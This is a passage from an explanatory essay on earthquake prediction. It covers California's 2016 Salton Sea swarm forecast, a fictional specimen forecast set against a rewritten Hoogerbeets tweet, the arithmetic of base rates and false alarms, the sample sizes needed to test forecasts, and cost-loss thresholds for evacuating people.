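Californian officials came close to meeting these requirements in 2016. On 26 September, a swarm that included three earthquakes above M4 began near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The next day, the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (CEPEC), the state's counterpart to NEPEC, sent its paper *The Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm of September 2016* (2016) to the governor's emergency office. The paper put the chance of an M7 or larger earthquake on the San Andreas at between 0.03% and 1%, and gave an end time of 9 a.m.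 on 4 October.

The council did not give a base rate, so readers could not tell how unusual the danger was. If, for illustration, an M7 strikes that part of the fault once every 200 years, the chance in a normal week is about 0.01%. The council's range would then be 3 to 100 times the normal level. No M7 followed on that part of the fault.

Both forecasts below are fictional. The one in the right-hand column is a rewrite of Hoogerbeets's "sooner or later" tweet of 3 February 2023 about the region around Turkey and Syria.

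| | Specimen forecast | The tweet, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Window (Universal Time) | 00:00 on 2 March to 00:00 on 9 March 2027 | 00:00 on 4 February to 00:00 on 11 February 2023 |
| Area | Epicentre at 35–36° N, 117–118° W; depth under 30 km | Epicentre at 29–39° N, 34–42° E; depth under 30 km |
| Moment magnitude | 6.0 or more | 7.0 to 8.0 |
| Probability of at least one | 1%, including 0.1% for M7.0 or more | 5% |
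| Base rate | 0.04% from the long-term average; 0.5% from ETAS | 0.04%, assuming one every 50 years |
| Deciding catalogue | USGS, as it stands on 9 June 2027 | USGS, as it stands on 11 May 2023 |
| Publication | Public register, 18:00 on 1 March 2027 | Public post, 3 February 2023 |
| Revision | None; any later forecast is scored separately, and the first qualifying earthquake ends this one | The same |
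| Record | Every earlier forecast and missed earthquake, on the same register | Every earlier SSGEOS warning and missed earthquake, with outcomes |

The specimen compares its forecast with two base rates, the long-term average and the ETAS probability, to show how much the forecaster's own method adds. The forecast probability is 25 times the long-term average, but ETAS alone gives about 12 times that average, so the forecaster's method only about doubles the ETAS probability.

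The original tweet lacks nearly everything in the right-hand column, and the dates are easy to choose in hindsight. If Hoogerbeets had published this version at the time, the M7.8 would have been a hit with about a 1 in 2,600 chance of happening by luck. Seismologists would have had good reason to examine his method and the rest of his record.

### Why most alarms from a good method would be false

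Suppose an earthquake of M6 or more strikes an area once every 50 years, or about once in 2,600 weeks. A method gives an alarm in 90% of the weeks with such an earthquake and in only 1% of quiet weeks. No method has shown anything close to this performance. Over an average 50 years, it would produce

correct alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alarms: 2,600 × 0.01 = 26

share of alarms that are correct: 0.9 / (0.9 + 26) = 3%

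In a week with an alarm, the chance of an earthquake would be nearly 90 times the base rate, but about 29 out of 30 alarms would be false. The method's promoters could also advertise that it was right in 99% of weeks, although someone who never predicted an earthquake would be right in 99.96%.

Catching every earthquake instead of 90% of them would raise the share of correct alarms only from 3.3% to 3.7%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

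| Quiet weeks with an alarm | False alarms in 50 years | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 78% |

A method's success rate also depends on how often earthquakes occur in the region, so a rate from one region does not apply to a quieter one. In an area that has an M6 every five years, the original method would be right 26% of the time, even though its signal would be no better.

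### How many forecasts a test needs

One outcome is a poor test of a 5% forecast. Suppose instead that a forecaster issues 100 separate forecasts of 5%, each for a window and area where the base rate is 0.05%. The expected number of hits is

if the forecasts are right: 100 × 0.05 = 5

if only the base rate applies: 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05

About one in 800 sets of a hundred forecasts would have two or more hits by chance. If the forecast probabilities are right, there is a 96% chance of at least two hits. A hundred forecasts are therefore enough to distinguish this method from chance.

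Exactly one hit would be harder to interpret, because it would be grounds for rejecting both chance and the forecaster's claim, an outcome that Jackson's description of testing allows. Chance would produce at least one hit slightly less than 5% of the time, but if the 5% probabilities were correct, there would be one hit or none only about 4% of the time. The most likely explanation would be that the method had some skill but its probabilities were too high.

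Checking whether the stated probabilities are accurate takes many more forecasts. Two to nine hits would be consistent with a true rate of 5%. A tester would need about 1,800 forecasts to measure that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

A smaller gain also takes longer to detect. If the forecast probability is 0.4% and the base rate is 0.1%, as in Japan's Nankai advisories, 2,000 forecasts should produce eight hits, compared with two by chance. Passing a test at the 5% level would require at least six hits, and even if the 0.4% forecast is correct, there is about a one in five chance of getting fewer.

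These calculations assume the forecasts are independent. If ten overlapping windows contain the same earthquake, one lucky guess counts as ten hits. A hundred forecasts issued during a single swarm are also much weaker evidence than a hundred spread over many swarms.

### Testable forecasts and useful forecasts

Jordan (2006) distinguishes a scientific prediction, which is a testable hypothesis, from a useful one, which is accurate and early enough for communities to act on. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) uses the same distinction. A forecast can meet one standard without meeting the other. M8's alarms are testable, but they cover too large an area and last too long for most decisions. The evacuation near Haicheng saved lives, although no official had issued a short-term prediction that others could test.

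A forecast is more useful if the public can see it. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues report in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* that Italy has produced weekly forecasts since 2013, but at first only authorised staff could see them, and regional governments gained access only recently. Scientists can test these forecasts, but a family deciding where to sleep cannot use them. New Zealand, by contrast, has published its forecasts since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2010.

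Officials must sometimes act on a warning that nobody has been able to test. In *Earthquake forewarning in the Cascadia region*, Gomberg, Atwater and colleagues (2015) considered possible warning signs in the Pacific Northwest, such as a change in the pattern of slow slip on the plate boundary. Most would have little or no precedent there. Officials could not wait for 100 similar cases before responding, so they would need a probability range wide enough to reflect how little anyone knew.

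### Which actions a forecast could justify

The 1976 report matches responses to time windows. A forecast covering decades can support building codes, land-use planning and disaster preparation, but not evacuation, since few people can leave home for years. A week is too short to rebuild a school, but a short-term prediction can justify alerting emergency crews, temporarily strengthening certain structures and evacuating buildings that may be unsafe.

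The cost–loss rule shows how quickly a longer window rules out evacuation. Suppose evacuation costs $50 per person per day, an earthquake would kill 0.4% of residents, and a life is valued at $10 million. The average loss from an earthquake is then $40,000 per resident. If people must stay away for the whole window, evacuation pays only above these probabilities:

| Length of the window | Cost per person | Probability needed |
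|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 | 0.13% |
| 1 week | $350 | 0.9% |
| 30 days | $1,500 | 4% |
| 9 months, as for RTP | $13,500 | 34% |
| 5 years, as for M8 | $91,300 | None is high enough |

A five-year alarm could justify strengthening hospitals or storing supplies if it raised the probability of an earthquake enough to change those decisions. It would not justify staying away from the area for all five years, even if it were certain to be right.

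The area affects the decision as well. Mizrahi and colleagues report that more than 10% of earthquakes of M6 or more from 1980 to 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,000 square kilometres, so the chance that the later earthquake would badly damage a particular town in a particular week is far smaller than the 10% that might seem to justify drastic action.

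As at L'Aquila, the threshold is lower for weak buildings. If 2% of a building's occupants would die in an earthquake, the threshold for leaving it for a week falls from 0.9% to about 0.2%. CEPEC's 2016 range ran from well below 0.2% to well above it. According to *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, an encyclopedia article, the council recommended a "prudent level of earthquake preparedness", and San Bernardino temporarily closed its city hall. Closing one building for a few days costs far less than evacuating a city.

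According to an essay on the USGS website, real warnings would narrow the time and place in small steps. Officials could then inspect hospitals when the probability rises over years, check emergency supplies when it rises over weeks, and empty weak buildings when it rises over days. Existing models can support some of the cheaper measures, especially after a strong earthquake. But Mizrahi and colleagues say that no model in official use can give a large earthquake a probability that decision-makers would consider high.
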